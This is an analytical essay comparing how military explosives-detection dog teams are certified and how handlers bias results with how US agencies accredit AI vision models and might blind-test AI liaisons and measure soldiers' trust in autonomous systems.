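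The table also shows how much the false alert rate matters, but the Air Force's test provides little information about it. Chapter 5 sets no separate limit on false alerts and requires only one search with nothing to find. If a team passes that search, the exact 95% confidence interval for its false alert rate runs from zero to 97.5%. The other trials also include plenty of clean objects, so an examiner would probably notice a dog that alerted everywhere. But telling a 1% rate from a 5% rate would take hundreds of clean searches.

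The Air Force forbids using a second dog to check a doubtful alert, on the grounds that it adds confusion and danger, especially if one dog alerts and the other does not. Bomb disposal specialists take over instead. The rule is sensible even though most alerts at a checkpoint may be false. Two dogs that learned from the same samples in the same kennel may well make the same mistakes, and a second search puts another team beside a possible bomb.

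In the checkpoint example, the dog does not alert on 94,910 items, and only five of them hold a bomb, or about one in 19,000. For soldiers about to enter a building where one door in ten has a charge behind it, a search without an alert lowers the risk at a door from one in ten to about one in 170. A soldier might still want to know which kind of search the handler means when he says the team is reliable.

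### Odours and conditions outside the test

The arithmetic so far applies only if the bombs resemble the samples, and homemade bombs often don't. A bomb-maker may mix potassium chlorate with a fuel, but dogs practise on the chlorate alone, because the Air Force forbids kennels to mix chlorates with anything in case the mixture explodes or catches fire.

In *Explosives detection by military working dogs* (2014), Lazarowski and Dorman tested whether dogs trained to detect pure potassium chlorate could also detect explosive mixtures containing it. The dogs reliably found the pure substance, but most missed at least one of the mixtures. A team like this could legitimately pass a test on pure potassium chlorate and still miss a bomb made with it.

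How dogs recognise odours may help explain this. According to *Canine Olfaction* (Kokocińska-Kusiak, Woszczyło and colleagues, 2021), a dog seems to identify an odour by the unique combination of receptors it activates. A fuel activates receptors of its own, so the mixture may smell new to the dog. Training with mixtures can reduce the problem. *Odor mixture training enhances dogs' olfactory detection of Home-Made Explosive precursors* (Hall and Wynne, 2018) found that it helped dogs detect the target.

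The Air Force lets kennels supplement training with homemade explosives, including some outside the nine standard odours. Kennels can use a type of substitute sample sold as True Scent for this training, but not for validations or certifications. A dog may therefore have useful experience that no formal test has measured. A soldier should ask the handler which substances and which mixtures the dog has found.

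A dog can also change between tests. Kokocińska-Kusiak and colleagues report that heat makes dogs search less well, that steroids make them need a higher concentration of an odour to notice it, and that the drug metronidazole made working dogs worse at detecting explosives. A dog that passed in February and takes metronidazole in June still has a valid certification. Its handler has to check its health every day and go with it to every veterinary appointment, so the handler should know about the drug and can report a change that the paperwork cannot show.

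The care that dogs receive is a larger problem. The DoD Office of Inspector General examined it in a February 2026 report. When inspectors visited the training school at Lackland in August 2024, 230 dogs there were not in training. Some were waiting to start or to move to a unit, and others were on medical hold. The rules require five hours of physical activity a day, but these dogs got walks of about ten minutes, at most four times a week, because the school had too few caretakers. Its commander had asked for a waiver, writing that the dogs received five hours of "holistic enrichment through inflatables, audio books, music, and scented bubble machines." The inspectors did not accept this as a substitute.

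The dogs suffered as a result. In the 2023 financial year, 22% of the 520 dogs in the school's care had intestinal disease, compared with 0.4% of the 1,527 dogs elsewhere. Inspectors also visited 12 kennels across the services and found ageing and unsatisfactory facilities at ten. They attributed four dog deaths between 2021 and 2023 to such conditions. The Air Force agreed with the aim of the recommendations and plans to have one caretaker for every six dogs at the school.

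These findings are about welfare, and mostly concern dogs that had no handler or certification at the time, so they are not evidence that certified teams miss bombs. But some kennel masters told the inspectors that dogs arrived from Lackland with behavioural problems or in need of retraining after long waits. A new handler must then correct these problems within the 90 days the pair has to meet the standard. Poor kennels could plausibly affect detection too, because metronidazole is a common treatment for Giardia, one of the intestinal infections that dogs brought with them from the school.

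### How a US intelligence agency accredits AI models

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses satellite and aerial images for the US military and intelligence services. Since January 2023 it has run the imagery side of Maven, a Pentagon project that uses computer vision to find objects in pictures and video. Soldiers and commanders who receive the results are in a similar position to a unit following a search dog, because few of them can judge how the model found a vehicle.

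In August 2024 the agency's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, announced a pilot scheme called Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models, or AGAIM (GEOINT means geospatial intelligence). According to DefenseScoop (2024), the scheme aims to create a new government standard for assessing whether computer vision models for national security are robust and reliable. Whitworth described the purpose more in terms of conduct, saying in Federal News Network's *NGA to launch $700M data labeling competition* (2024) that anyone who touches the agency's code should understand that "we're staying principled."

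NGA says accreditation evaluates the methods and robustness of a programme's "model development and test procedures". An assessor would therefore look at how engineers built and tested their model. For a dog, this would be like inspecting the kennel's training plan and how it runs validations, rather than hiding 18 samples and watching the dog search.

By inspecting the procedures, an assessor can discover that the engineers tested a model on pictures much like those it trained on, which would inflate its score. A similar inspection of a kennel might have revealed that nobody tests dogs on mixtures. But to judge how often the model will be right over a particular stretch of desert in a sandstorm, an analyst needs results from similar images, not just evidence of good procedures.

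NGA also has a programme for the people who code or use the models, called GEOINT Responsible AI Training (GREAT). The agency held pilot classes in April and May 2024. According to MeriTalk's *NGA Launches New AI Accreditation Pilot*, the training covers ethical use and the problems that arise at each stage of an AI system's life. NGA's web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says that developers and users will learn to assess risk and responsibility, and that the training reflects the law of armed conflict. In June 2026 the page still said that NGA was "establishing" the certification programme.

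The training resembles the Lackland course, which prepares students to work with dogs in general. Handlers later qualify with a particular dog, but the agency does not describe a similar stage in which analysts qualify on a particular model.

| | Air Force explosives team | NGA model accreditation | NGA training certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | One dog and one handler | A model and the procedures behind it | A developer or user |
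| Basis | Searches for hidden samples | Review of development and testing | Training in risk and responsibility |
| Who decides | Kennel master, then commander | NGA runs the scheme; its AI page names no examiner | NGA runs the scheme; its AI page names no examiner |
| How long it lasts | Validation 180 days, certification one year | No term on NGA's AI page | No term on NGA's AI page |
| What a change of person means | The new pair must pass again | No rule on NGA's AI page | The certificate belongs to the person |

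As NGA describes the two schemes, one accredits models and the other certifies people, and neither certifies a person and a model as a pair. One reason to keep them separate is that a vision model produces the same output whoever is looking at the screen, whereas a dog may respond differently to each handler. Another is that NGA serves many analysts, and certifying each of them on each model would take a lot of time.

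Yet analysts differ in how they use the model's output. One may accept nearly every object the model marks, while another may reject correct detections because the last ten were wrong. The base rate problem makes both reactions likely. NGA uses computer vision to search broad areas, most of which presumably contain nothing of interest, so even an accurate model could produce mostly false detections there. An accredited model and a trained analyst could perform badly together even if each is good alone, and certifying them separately would not reveal the problem.

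A joint test would be much easier for NGA than for a kennel. The agency says Maven has generated millions of data labels, and it planned in 2024 to spend more than $700 million on labelling images. NGA could give an analyst and a model a large set of images with known contents, and count what the analyst finally reports. If the pair found 950 of 1,000 vehicles, the exact interval for its detection rate would be 93.5% to 96.3%, compared with 75.1% to 99.9% for the dog team that found 19 out of 20. Thousands of empty images would also provide a usable false alert rate, which the Air Force's single blank search cannot provide.

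NGA would also need a rule for when the result expires. If it copied the dog rules, an analyst would have to pass again after moving to a different model or going a month without using the current one. Updates are harder to classify, since one might change the model only slightly or so much that it is effectively a different model.

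## Experiments on how handlers affect what a dog reports

The Air Force's testing standards do not require a blind test, so a handler may know where the samples are. That could skew the test, because handlers steer the dog's search, react to what it does and decide whether it has alerted, and they may do all of this differently when they expect to find something.

### Eighteen teams in an empty church

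In *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011) tested whether handlers' expectations alone could produce alerts. They recruited 18 law-enforcement dog teams certified to detect drugs, explosives or both. The dogs had two to seven years of experience, and some handlers had far more. The researchers chose a church as the test site because it was unlikely ever to have held drugs or explosives, according to their university (UC Davis, 2011).

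The researchers told the handlers that each of four rooms might contain up to three of their target scents, and that red paper in two of the rooms marked where a scent was. None of the rooms contained a target scent. One room had only the paper. Another had hidden sausage and tennis balls, to attract the dogs to a wrong place. A third had paper at the spot where sausage and balls were hidden, and the last had neither paper nor decoys. Each team searched every room twice, for five minutes at a time, making 144 searches. An observer who did not know whether the rooms held targets recorded where the handler called an alert.

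The handlers called 225 alerts, all of them false. Erowid's *False Alerts* reports that 123 searches produced at least one alert and only 21 produced none. One team apparently never alerted, so it accounts for eight of those 21. The other 17 teams called at least one false alert in 123 of their 136 searches, or 90%.

The average number of alerts was about the same in all four rooms, but in the rooms with red paper, alerts clustered at the paper. The paper also attracted more alerts than the hidden sausage and tennis balls did, which suggests that the handlers' beliefs influenced the alerts more than the dogs' own interests did. Searches without any alert were more common in the rooms without paper.

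The clustering of alerts around the red paper is the best evidence in the experiment, since a dog has no reason to care about red paper. The total of 225 alerts is harder to interpret because handlers had reason to expect scents in every room, including the one with no paper or decoys. We therefore don't know how often the same teams would alert if their handlers expected to find nothing. The experiment shows that a handler's belief can affect where alerts happen, but not how many of the alerts that belief caused.

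If a team behaved this way on a real search, its alerts would be almost worthless. Suppose a place has a one in ten chance of holding a bomb, and the team alerts in 95% of searches where there is a bomb and 85% of searches where there is none. An alert then raises the chance of a bomb to only 11%, compared with 68% for a team with the same detection rate but a 5% false alert rate. The church was set up to mislead handlers, so the false alert rate on ordinary searches is presumably much lower than 85%.

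### Cueing the dog or miscalling the alert

Two mistakes could have produced these results. One is cueing, in which a handler gives the dog a signal, often without realising it, that leads it to perform its trained response. The classic case is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to count but was responding to tiny movements by the people watching. *Cueing and Probable Cause* (Ensminger and Papet, 2011) lists ways handlers cued dogs during tests that Papet ran, including circling back to a spot, staring at it, tightening the leash and standing still near a likely hiding place. A dog that responds to such a cue does sit down, and everyone present can see it.

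The other possibility is that the dog never alerted. A handler who expected a scent at the red paper may have seen the dog pause there and called an alert in good faith.

Lit and colleagues could not tell which had happened, because the observers recorded the handlers' calls without judging the dogs' behaviour, and nobody filmed the searches. Lit said that someone should repeat the study with video. Ensminger and Papet describe a filmed 2010 experiment in which dogs followed human scent taken from bomb fragments. Two dogs picked out the wrong person, and the video convinced the researchers that the handlers had cued them.

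Misreading the dog and cueing it are mistakes that need different remedies. A second expert watching the same search could disagree with a handler who misreads the dog, but will see a good alert if the handler cues it. Not telling the handler where the samples are prevents both mistakes in a test, but a handler on a real search may still have suspicions.

Gunnar Fulmer, a police dog handler in Washington state, told NPR in *Eliminating Police Bias When Handling Drug-Sniffing Dogs* (2017) that his department's dogs alert about 99% of the time. He explained that officers mainly use the dogs to confirm what they already suspect. The 99% figure could mean that the officers' suspicions are nearly always right or that the dogs are picking up on those suspicions. If the dogs are picking up on them, Ensminger and Papet point out, an alert adds no evidence beyond the officer's suspicion.

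### Objections to the church experiment

Dog trainers and handlers denounced the study, partly because the researchers had deceived the participants. Lit could not get their cooperation for further research and later called the study "a real career-ender". The complaint about deception doesn't affect the results, but the loss of cooperation may help explain why nobody repeated the experiment soon afterwards.

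Ensminger and Papet object that the dogs may have been responding to real odours. To keep up the pretence, an experimenter carried a box of marijuana samples and a bag of gunpowder samples into each room at the start of each day and briefly set them down by the door. The samples were in sealed plastic bags, but the bag held about 170 grams of gunpowder, while many trainers use between one and ten. Some odour may have stayed behind, and this could have affected every room. The rooms also contained art supplies and a first-aid kit, whose contents might have smelled like something the dogs were trained to detect.

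Lit and colleagues had partly answered this in their paper. No dog alerted at the doors where the containers had stood, and they argued that dogs train to find the source of an odour rather than scattered traces. Ensminger and Papet reply that dogs do learn to follow traces to a source. Some handlers suggested instead that dogs were alerting where earlier dogs had left saliva. Lit and colleagues answered that saliva would not explain why the pattern of alerts differed between rooms with and without paper.

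Stray odours may have caused some of the 225 alerts, but odour by the door would not draw dogs to red paper elsewhere in the room. The objections weaken the total number of alerts much more than they weaken the clustering around the red paper.

Ensminger and Papet also argue that the church resembled police work in which a handler has good information that drugs are in a car. An officer with only a hunch might be less easily misled. This is reasonable, but it should not much reassure an army, whose handlers often search a house because intelligence officers believe it contains explosives.

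### Telling handlers how many targets to expect

DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020), in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, avoided deception and filmed the searches. They tested 20 professional teams and 39 sport teams, whose dogs find essential oils in competitions. Each team searched three areas, with one target in each of the first two and none in the third. The researchers told about half the handlers that there were exactly two targets and that one area had none. They told the others only that there were three areas to search.

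| Measure in the empty area | Professional teams | Sport teams |
|---|---|---|
| Teams that called a false alert | 40% | 51% |
| Effect of knowing the number on false alerts | none detected (*p* = 0.47) | none detected (*p* = 0.62) |
| Extra search time without that knowledge | 7 seconds (*p* = 0.85) | 69 seconds (*p* = 0.004) |
| Dog's looks back at the handler without that knowledge | no clear difference | about three times as many (*p* = 0.01) |

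The information changed how sport teams searched but did not detectably change how often either group called false alerts. This is consistent with the church experiment, because DeChant and colleagues gave handlers true information about the number of targets, whereas Lit and colleagues gave handlers false information about where targets were.

The information may also have barely changed what handlers expected. In a questionnaire afterwards, both groups reported similar expectations of finding a target in the third area. Half the professional teams had missed the target in the first area, and a handler who knew there were two targets but had found only one had good reason to keep looking. The professional comparison also had only ten teams in each group. At a false alert rate of 40%, the margin of error on the difference is about 43 percentage points either way, so the comparison could have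 missed a large effect.

Eight of the sport handlers who knew the number of targets found both and were told immediately that they were right. They could have worked out that the third area was empty, but two of them still called an alert there. They may have trusted the dog more than the briefing, or lost count.

The films also showed that when professional teams missed a target, their dogs had sniffed at the hiding place for an average of 9.5 seconds longer than at a comparable spot nearby. For sport dogs the difference was three seconds. Some dogs had probably noticed the odour without responding clearly enough for the handler to call it. A more observant handler might have caught these cases, but DeChant and colleagues warn that a handler who strongly expects a target might turn long sniffs into false alerts.

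### When the examiner does not know either

An examiner who knows the answer can also give it away. *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research* warns that the examiner's behaviour can cue the dog and the handler. NIST's *Double-Blind Assessment* defines a double-blind test as one in which neither the assessor nor the handler knows whether there is a target or where it is.

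DeChant and colleagues ran a second experiment on this with 14 of the professional teams and all 39 sport teams. Teams were about as accurate when the judge watched them as when she faced a wall. But the judge knew where the target was both times, so neither search was double-blind by NIST's definition. She was also a researcher who knew about accidental cueing. The result suggests that a careful judge can avoid giving the answer away, but it is weaker evidence that judges in general do.

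Certification records suggest a bigger problem. In a 2026 study, Adele Quigley-McBride and colleagues analysed six years of drug detection tests by 133 teams. (The abstract appears in Behaviorist Book Club's *Strengthening operational performance in canine detection teams with double-blind certification testing*.) Teams passed 94% of vehicle searches and 100% of luggage searches when only the handler was blind, but 72% and 88% when the evaluator was blind too.

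Some teams may have relied on the evaluator's reactions. The double-blind searches may also have been harder for another reason, such as handlers being less sure when to stop. Many teams that failed a double-blind test passed on their second attempt, so practice may solve much of the problem.

Fred Helfers, a retired police handler, designs double-blind tests for a dog association in the Pacific Northwest. According to NPR, he rolls dice beforehand to decide which cars or suitcases will hold drugs, so that handlers cannot guess a pattern. Nobody in the room during a test knows what he rolled. Sometimes the dice leave several searches in a row empty, and some new teams have failed at that point. Helfers thinks the handlers could not accept that there was nothing to find and kept working the car until they saw an alert that wasn't there.

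### Changing the handler

A handler can affect the result even without knowing which samples are targets. In *You Are Not My Handler!*, Jamieson, Baxter and Murray (2018) tested nine dogs with the woman who had trained them and with a woman they had just met. The research dogs had three months of training and searched for tiger droppings hidden in a line of bricks. The new handler had notes on each dog and about half an hour of practice. Each dog checked 144 samples with each handler, and neither handler knew which 16 were targets.

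The dogs found significantly more targets with their trainer than with the new handler (*p* = 0.045). They were more distracted with the new handler, and the more time a dog spent distracted, the fewer targets it found (a correlation of −0.92). On average, 80.9% of a dog's alerts were correct with the trainer and 53.5% with the new handler, though with so few dogs this difference could be chance (*p* = 0.114).

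The lower average is misleading because three dogs found nothing for the new handler and count as zero. If the average covers all nine dogs, the other six must have been right about 80% of the time, which is close to the overall figure with the trainer. The new handler's main effect may have been that some dogs more or less stopped working.

The order of testing may also have contributed. Of the four dogs that worked with the new handler before their trainer, three found nothing for her and the fourth did very poorly. The five dogs that began with their trainer all found at least some targets for the new handler. So a stranger may be a particular problem when the test is also new, which is roughly the situation of a dog arriving at a new base.

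Familiarity was also confounded with training, because the familiar handler had done all of the dogs' training. The experiment still supports the Army's warning about sudden changes of handler and raises doubts about short handovers. Jamieson and colleagues report that Belgian military teams count as fully operational after two weeks together.

### What handlers think of the tests

Handlers seem well aware that they affect their dogs' results. For *Insights from the field*, Sucher, Medrano and colleagues (2026) surveyed explosives dog handlers in the United States and received 102 responses, 62 of them complete. They also interviewed handlers at two of the three sites where Karpinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Explosive detection canines in the field*, tested 56 teams against a national standard. Handlers who dislike being tested were probably less likely to be at those sites.

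One interviewee said that a dog, unlike a gun, works differently depending on who handles it. Another had learned that "you trained for the alert, but then you read the change" in the dog's behaviour. A third said that when a handler gets frustrated, the dog soon does too.

Handlers also complained that everyday training was too easy and too unlike their work. One described searching 500 cars in a row with nothing in any of them, which is hard to reproduce in training. Many liked the trial because it exposed weaknesses, and one said it was better to make mistakes there than in the field. Quigley-McBride and colleagues surveyed 20 handlers, who were also positive about double-blind tests. They found these tests harder but thought them good for their confidence.

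FIU's *new study reveals gaps in bomb sniffing dog training resources*, a university news report, adds that handlers often knew where the explosives were during training. This affects the training log as well as the dog. A handler who knows the location will find the dog easy to read and record a high score, which is weak evidence of how the team would do in a search where nobody knows. A log would be more useful if it noted which searches were blind.

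### A blind test for an AI liaison

A unit relies on the dog and handler together to find bombs, so a test in which the handler knows the answer doesn't measure how well the team can find them. Likewise, a liaison should be tested before the results are known. A liaison who knows an AI system well should be able to predict where it will fail, whereas anyone can explain a success after seeing it.

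Take a system that marks vehicles in aerial images, and a liaison who has used it for six months. A blind test could work as follows:

1. An examiner from outside the unit and the developer collects 400 images that neither the liaison nor the system has seen. They come from the kinds of places where the unit expects to work. Analysts establish what is in each one, and the examiner locks the answers away.
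2. A technician runs the system on all the images and stores the outputs.
3. The liaison looks at each image, without the output, and writes down the probability that the system got it wrong.
4. The liaison then sees the output, still without the answer, and writes down a revised probability.
5. The examiner reveals the answers after the liaison has handed in every forecast.

The person supervising the session should not know the outputs or the answers. The liaison should not know how many failures to expect. Some batches should contain no failures, like Helfers's empty cars.

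The forecasts at step 3 test whether the liaison can tell if a system is safe to launch, which matters most for a weapon that nobody can call back. Step 4 is closer to what a handler does when reading a dog, because the liaison has the system's response and must judge whether to believe it.

Scoring needs some care. Suppose the system fails on 40 of the 400 images. A liaison who always predicts success will be right 90% of the time while warning of nothing. Jamieson and colleagues found the same problem with dogs: the three that found no targets for the new handler still scored at least 98% for ignoring the wrong samples. A better measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between each forecast *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the system failed and 0 if it did not:

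Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ(*p* − *o*)²

A lower score is better. Someone who knew only the system's average failure rate and gave every image a 10% chance of failure would score 0.090. Suppose the liaison instead gives 50 images a 60% chance of failure and the other 350 a 3% chance, and the system fails on 30 of the 50 and 10 of the 350. The liaison scores 0.054. If the unit ignores the system on the 50 doubtful images, the failure rate among the results it uses falls from 10% to 2.9%, but it also gives up 20 correct results.

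But a good score does not prove that the six months were useful, because anyone can see that a foggy image will be difficult. An experienced image analyst who has never used the system should therefore make forecasts for the same images. If the analyst does as well as the liaison, the liaison's familiarity with the system adds nothing. This would directly test Wood's claim that familiarity matters.

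Stored outputs also let an examiner separate misreading from cueing, which Lit and colleagues could not do. If ten liaisons judge the same output, any disagreement must come from how they read it. To look for cueing, the examiner can have each liaison run the system on the same images and compare the results with the stored ones. This matters most for a system that takes typed questions, because a liaison can hint at the answer in the question.

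The examiner could repeat the red paper trick by telling half the liaisons that a senior officer thinks highly of the system. If this changes their forecasts, they are partly passing on the officer's opinion. Because of what happened to Lit, the examiner should first ask the liaisons to agree to a test in which some of the background information is false.

The main practical limit is the number of failures. In the example, the liaison flagged 30 of the 40 failures, and the exact 95% confidence interval for that rate is 59% to 87%. For a system that fails once in 1,000 images, an examiner would need about 40,000 images to get 40 failures. Choosing harder images would reduce the number of images needed, but the liaison's forecasts would apply to those harder images rather than to ordinary work.

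Private forecasts also do not show whether a liaison will speak up when doing so is awkward. A unit could test this in an exercise by having the liaison seal a written forecast and then brief a commander who is impatient to launch. If the sealed forecast gives a 40% chance of failure and the liaison tells the commander that the risk is small, the liaison understands the system well enough but is not being candid.

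## Training dog teams and AI systems with the units that rely on them

A dog team can pass every test and still be of little use to a platoon that has never worked with one. The soldiers need to know where to walk, how to behave near the dog and how far they can rely on a search by this team, and they may have only a few days to learn it.

### Preparing a unit for a dog

The commander first has to ask for the right kind of dog, and the U.S. Army recommends taking the kennel master's advice. A combat tracker dog can track bombers from the place where they hid, but it can't find explosives, so it would be the wrong dog for clearing a road. The Army says dogs with a single task generally excel at it, partly because their handlers have only one skill to keep up.

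Before the team starts work in the country, it goes through another validation and trains on explosives that troops have found there. Dogs in the United States practise on small quantities, so the Army wants deployed dogs to practise on larger ones too. With enough rest, a dog can work in hot, humid weather within two weeks, but it may need about 60 days to acclimatise fully. Air conditioning slows this down, so a platoon leader who gives the dog the coolest vehicle may be making it less fit for the patrol.

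The Army's manual includes a sample briefing for handlers to give commanders. Some of the most useful advice a handler can give is about when not to search. Fuel and oil can damage a dog's sense of smell, so searches near them should be rare and short. Dogs have no protective clothing for chemically contaminated areas. They may refuse to cross rubble or broken glass, and they can accidentally set off a booby trap. For these reasons, the Army advises units to combine dogs with other equipment and methods.

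A handler who advises against searching a fuel depot in the afternoon heat also gives the commander some evidence that the handler is candid. If the handler reports the next day that a road is clear, the commander has more reason to believe it than if the handler had agreed to every search.

Soldiers need to rehearse some situations with a dog team as well as hear about them. A dog may become protective when its handler is badly wounded, which could keep a medic away, so the platoon should decide beforehand who will approach the dog and how. A tracker dog must stay within the range of the patrol's electronic countermeasures, so the soldier carrying them has to keep up with the dog.

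A demonstration also helps by showing soldiers what an alert looks like, but it is weak evidence of the team's skill unless it is blind.

### How soldiers affect the dog's search

Joint training can improve a dog's searches, because the people around the dog affect how well it works. For *Expert Perspectives on the Performance of Explosive Detection Canines* (2021), Farr, Otto and Szymczak interviewed 17 American experts about what makes explosives dogs perform worse. Fourteen of the 17 had trained such dogs, and nine had worked in the military.

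The experts said that a dog may respond to soldiers' excitement before a raid, or to their boredom when they search the same place again. People can also distract a dog by petting it, staring at it, shouting or running. A platoon that learns to leave the dog alone therefore makes the dog slightly more reliable, whether or not anyone trusts it more.

Handlers get bored as well. One expert described a "Groundhog Day effect" among handlers who search the same site two or three times a week. They interact less with the dog and check only the obvious places. If somebody then finds batteries and wires nearby, they become too involved and stop letting the dog work independently. The experiments on handlers' expectations suggest that this could lead to false alerts.

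Farr and colleagues describe an especially dangerous failure: a dog working out of its handler's sight may refuse to enter a room because the floor feels strange, and the soldiers may assume that the room is clear. Soldiers normally leave the dog to its handler, but in this case another soldier might be the only one able to see that the dog never went in. A unit could rehearse a simple report for soldiers to give when they see this happen.

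Other factors, such as a helicopter flight, can affect a dog's work without the handler noticing any change. Farr and colleagues also suggest that repeated false responses, such as those to fuels that smell like explosives, may make handlers and the people they support trust the dog less.

These are the opinions of experienced people, and the interviews can't show how much each factor matters. Farr and colleagues present these opinions as a starting point for experiments. Every expert still stressed preparation, and as a group they concluded that dogs with no other job are the best at finding explosives.

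### Infantrymen as handlers

The US Marine Corps used single-purpose dogs on a large scale in Afghanistan to search for improvised explosive devices (IEDs), the homemade bombs that killed more American troops there than anything else. According to the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory (2012), the programme began as one of its experiments. Breaking Defense's *Marines Give Counter IED Program More Bite* (2011) reports that the programme grew from a handful of dogs in 2007 to hundreds by the assault on the Taliban stronghold of Marjah.

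All the dogs were Labradors. They worked off the leash ahead of a patrol, and handlers directed them with whistles and arm signals. They could recognise 17 odours associated with homemade explosives, according to Stence (2011), in *The New Breed*, whose article gives the figures for a planned expansion:

| | Before the expansion | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs in the programme | 315 | 647 |
| Dogs on deployment | about 130 | about 285 |
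| Dogs in a typical infantry battalion | 13 | 34 |
| Contract trainers in Afghanistan | 3 | 12 |

The handlers were ordinary Marines who took on a dog for one deployment. *Face of Defense*, an article from DVIDS, the US military's news service, describes one of them, a mortarman who kept training his dog after missions while the others relaxed. Before they left, these handlers had about five weeks of basic instruction, four weeks of training with their unit and a one-week refresher. The basic course taught them to read a dog's body language, according to DVIDS's *Dog handlers prepare for Afghanistan*. Watson (2012) reports that by March 2012 one battalion's handlers had taken the course with their own dogs and then spent six weeks working with them at a large desert exercise in California.

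Lieutenant Colonel Kenneth Burger, who ran the programme, told Stence that the short training made the contract trainers very important. They deployed with the units, supervised training and taught the dogs the smell of local explosives. The expansion would have cut the number of dogs per trainer from 43 to about 24.

The mortarman was fairly new to dogs, so his word was less well informed than that of a handler borrowed from the military police. But his fellow Marines already knew him, and they probably found his word easier to trust than that of a borrowed handler, who may be a stranger to the platoon. An army that appoints AI liaisons will face the same choice between expertise and familiarity, and could copy the Marines' solution of training someone from inside the unit and sending an outside expert along.

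### How well the Marines' dogs worked

Lieutenant General Michael Oates, who directed the Pentagon's organisation for defeating IEDs, gave the best-known figure in DVIDS's *General Sees Progress in Counter-IED Fight*. He said that troops had found about half of all IEDs since 2004. Foot patrols with a local partner and a dog did best, sometimes finding 80%, though they also took the greatest risk.

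The difference between 50% and 80% doesn't measure how much the dogs contributed, because a local partner may notice that people are avoiding a path, and anyone on foot can see disturbed soil that a driver would miss. In the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments' *Foot Patrols Boost IED Detection*, an analyst and retired Marine officer gives most of the credit to wary infantrymen, "perhaps with" a dog or a hand-held detector.

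Oates called dogs the best detectors in October 2010. Less than two years later, a spokesman for his organisation said it was "sort of de-emphasizing them" because hand-held sensors and other tools had "greater statistical success" (The Washington Times, 2012). The spokesman's claim is no better evidence than Oates's unless the sensors and the dogs searched similar ground.

Burger, franker than either of them, said there was plenty of anecdotal evidence that the dogs helped, but that progress was difficult to quantify. The Marines had just started to collect monthly data relating the number of patrols with dogs to the number of bombs found. Such data could easily mislead, because commanders presumably send dogs where they expect bombs. Suppose 100 patrols with dogs pass 50 bombs and find 30, while 100 patrols without dogs use quieter roads, pass ten bombs and find eight. The patrols with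 dogs find nearly four times as many bombs, but they miss 40% of those they pass, while the others miss 20%.

Experiments can avoid this problem, and researchers had already run some in Afghanistan. *Environmental determinants of landmine detection by dogs* (Sargisson, McLean and colleagues, 2012) describes tests in 2002 and 2003 of the strengths and weaknesses of 39 mine detection dogs in different environments. The Marines could have run similar tests by hiding samples along patrol routes and comparing teams with and without dogs.

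By November 2012, as American forces left, the Marines needed only 139 dogs, according to Marine Corps Systems Command's *IED detection dogs retire after heroic service* (2012).

### Commanders who have never worked with a dog

The Army has repeatedly built up its dog programmes in wartime and cut them afterwards, according to its 2011 manual. *Employing Military Working Dogs in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (Spook and Campbell, 2024) describes the latest cuts. The National Training Center in California, where large units practise for war, had hosted only three dogs since 2022, although it is the only such centre with dog handlers on its training staff. Army doctrine did not explain how to use dogs in a large war, and combat commanders were unfamiliar with the doctrine that existed.

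The Army also stopped funding its course for off-leash explosives dogs in the 2024 financial year. Spook and Campbell expect the Army to run out of these dogs between 2030 and 2032, and estimate that rebuilding the capability would take two to three years.

They think this is a mistake because of how armies were using dogs in Ukraine and Gaza. Ukrainian forces used them to find explosives in rubble and captured trenches, where scattered shrapnel makes metal detectors less useful. Israeli forces sent them into tunnels and were losing several dozen a week. This information comes from an interview with one British officer, so the numbers are uncertain. With losses that high, few teams would have months to become familiar to a unit. Units would depend more on what they had learned about dog teams in general, which the Army had largely stopped teaching them.

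### What officers expected of autonomous weapons

Most soldiers have even less experience of autonomous weapons than of dogs, and surveys suggest what attitudes they might bring to joint training. Galliott and Wyatt's *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020) reports a 2019 survey that asked more than 800 Australian officer cadets whether they would deploy in a team with robots. Nearly all were willing if a human controlled every function, but 51.7% were willing if the robot could decide, based on its programming, to use force in predefined areas.

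When the robot was fully autonomous, 42% of Navy cadets, 48% of Army cadets and 50% of Air Force cadets were unwilling or somewhat unwilling. Galliott and Wyatt call this a majority, but the overall figure is about 47% when weighted by the number of cadets from each service. Twenty-seven cadets were reluctant even when the robot was under complete human control, although Australian forces already used remotely controlled gun turrets. Galliott and Wyatt concluded that cadets needed factual training about such systems.

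Lushenko surveyed nearly 100 officers at two American war colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine descriptions of an imaginary AI technology in a war with a major power, and rated their trust in it from one to five. The descriptions varied at random, so Lushenko could estimate how much each feature affected trust. Trust dropped sharply when a system was both lethal and autonomous. It was higher when humans supervised the system and when it rarely misidentified targets. One officer wanted accuracy above 95% from any strike system with no human to hold accountable.

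A month later, Lushenko asked nearly 500 American cadets similar questions. They were more trusting than the senior officers, and more willing to work with inaccurate systems, especially if these contributed a lot to the mission. The cadets may have judged the systems correctly, since someone can know a system's exact error rate and still think the mission is worth the errors.

Neither survey involved a real machine, and AI systems have changed a great deal since. The results show what officers and cadets thought before they had much chance to train with such weapons, so they are weak evidence of how trust would develop with experience.

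### Soldiers and pilots who train with AI systems

The US Air Force has created an Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada for its collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets designed to fly alongside piloted fighters. It became a full unit in June 2025. The unit works out how to use the aircraft, partly in simulations, while engineers are still developing them. Its members therefore gain experience with the aircraft early, as Wood recommends for liaisons. Pilots in other squadrons will not have that experience, and will need either their own practice or advice from someone who has it. Somebody also has to measure separately whether pilots trust the aircraft too much or too little, because working out good tactics doesn't establish that.

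The Pentagon set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation in 2023 to develop such measurements. As part of this effort, an Army laboratory in New Jersey studied trust in AI-enabled weapons. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes six events with 114 soldiers in total, mostly infantry. The main weapons were four-legged robots with guns and drones that drop munitions.

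| Event | Soldiers | What they did | When they answered questions about trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop wargame | 13 | Planned attacks with and without armed robots | After each scenario |
| Drone demonstrations | 10 | Handled drones, watched live drops and heard explanations of failures | After each demonstration |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated drone and a simulated robot | After using them |
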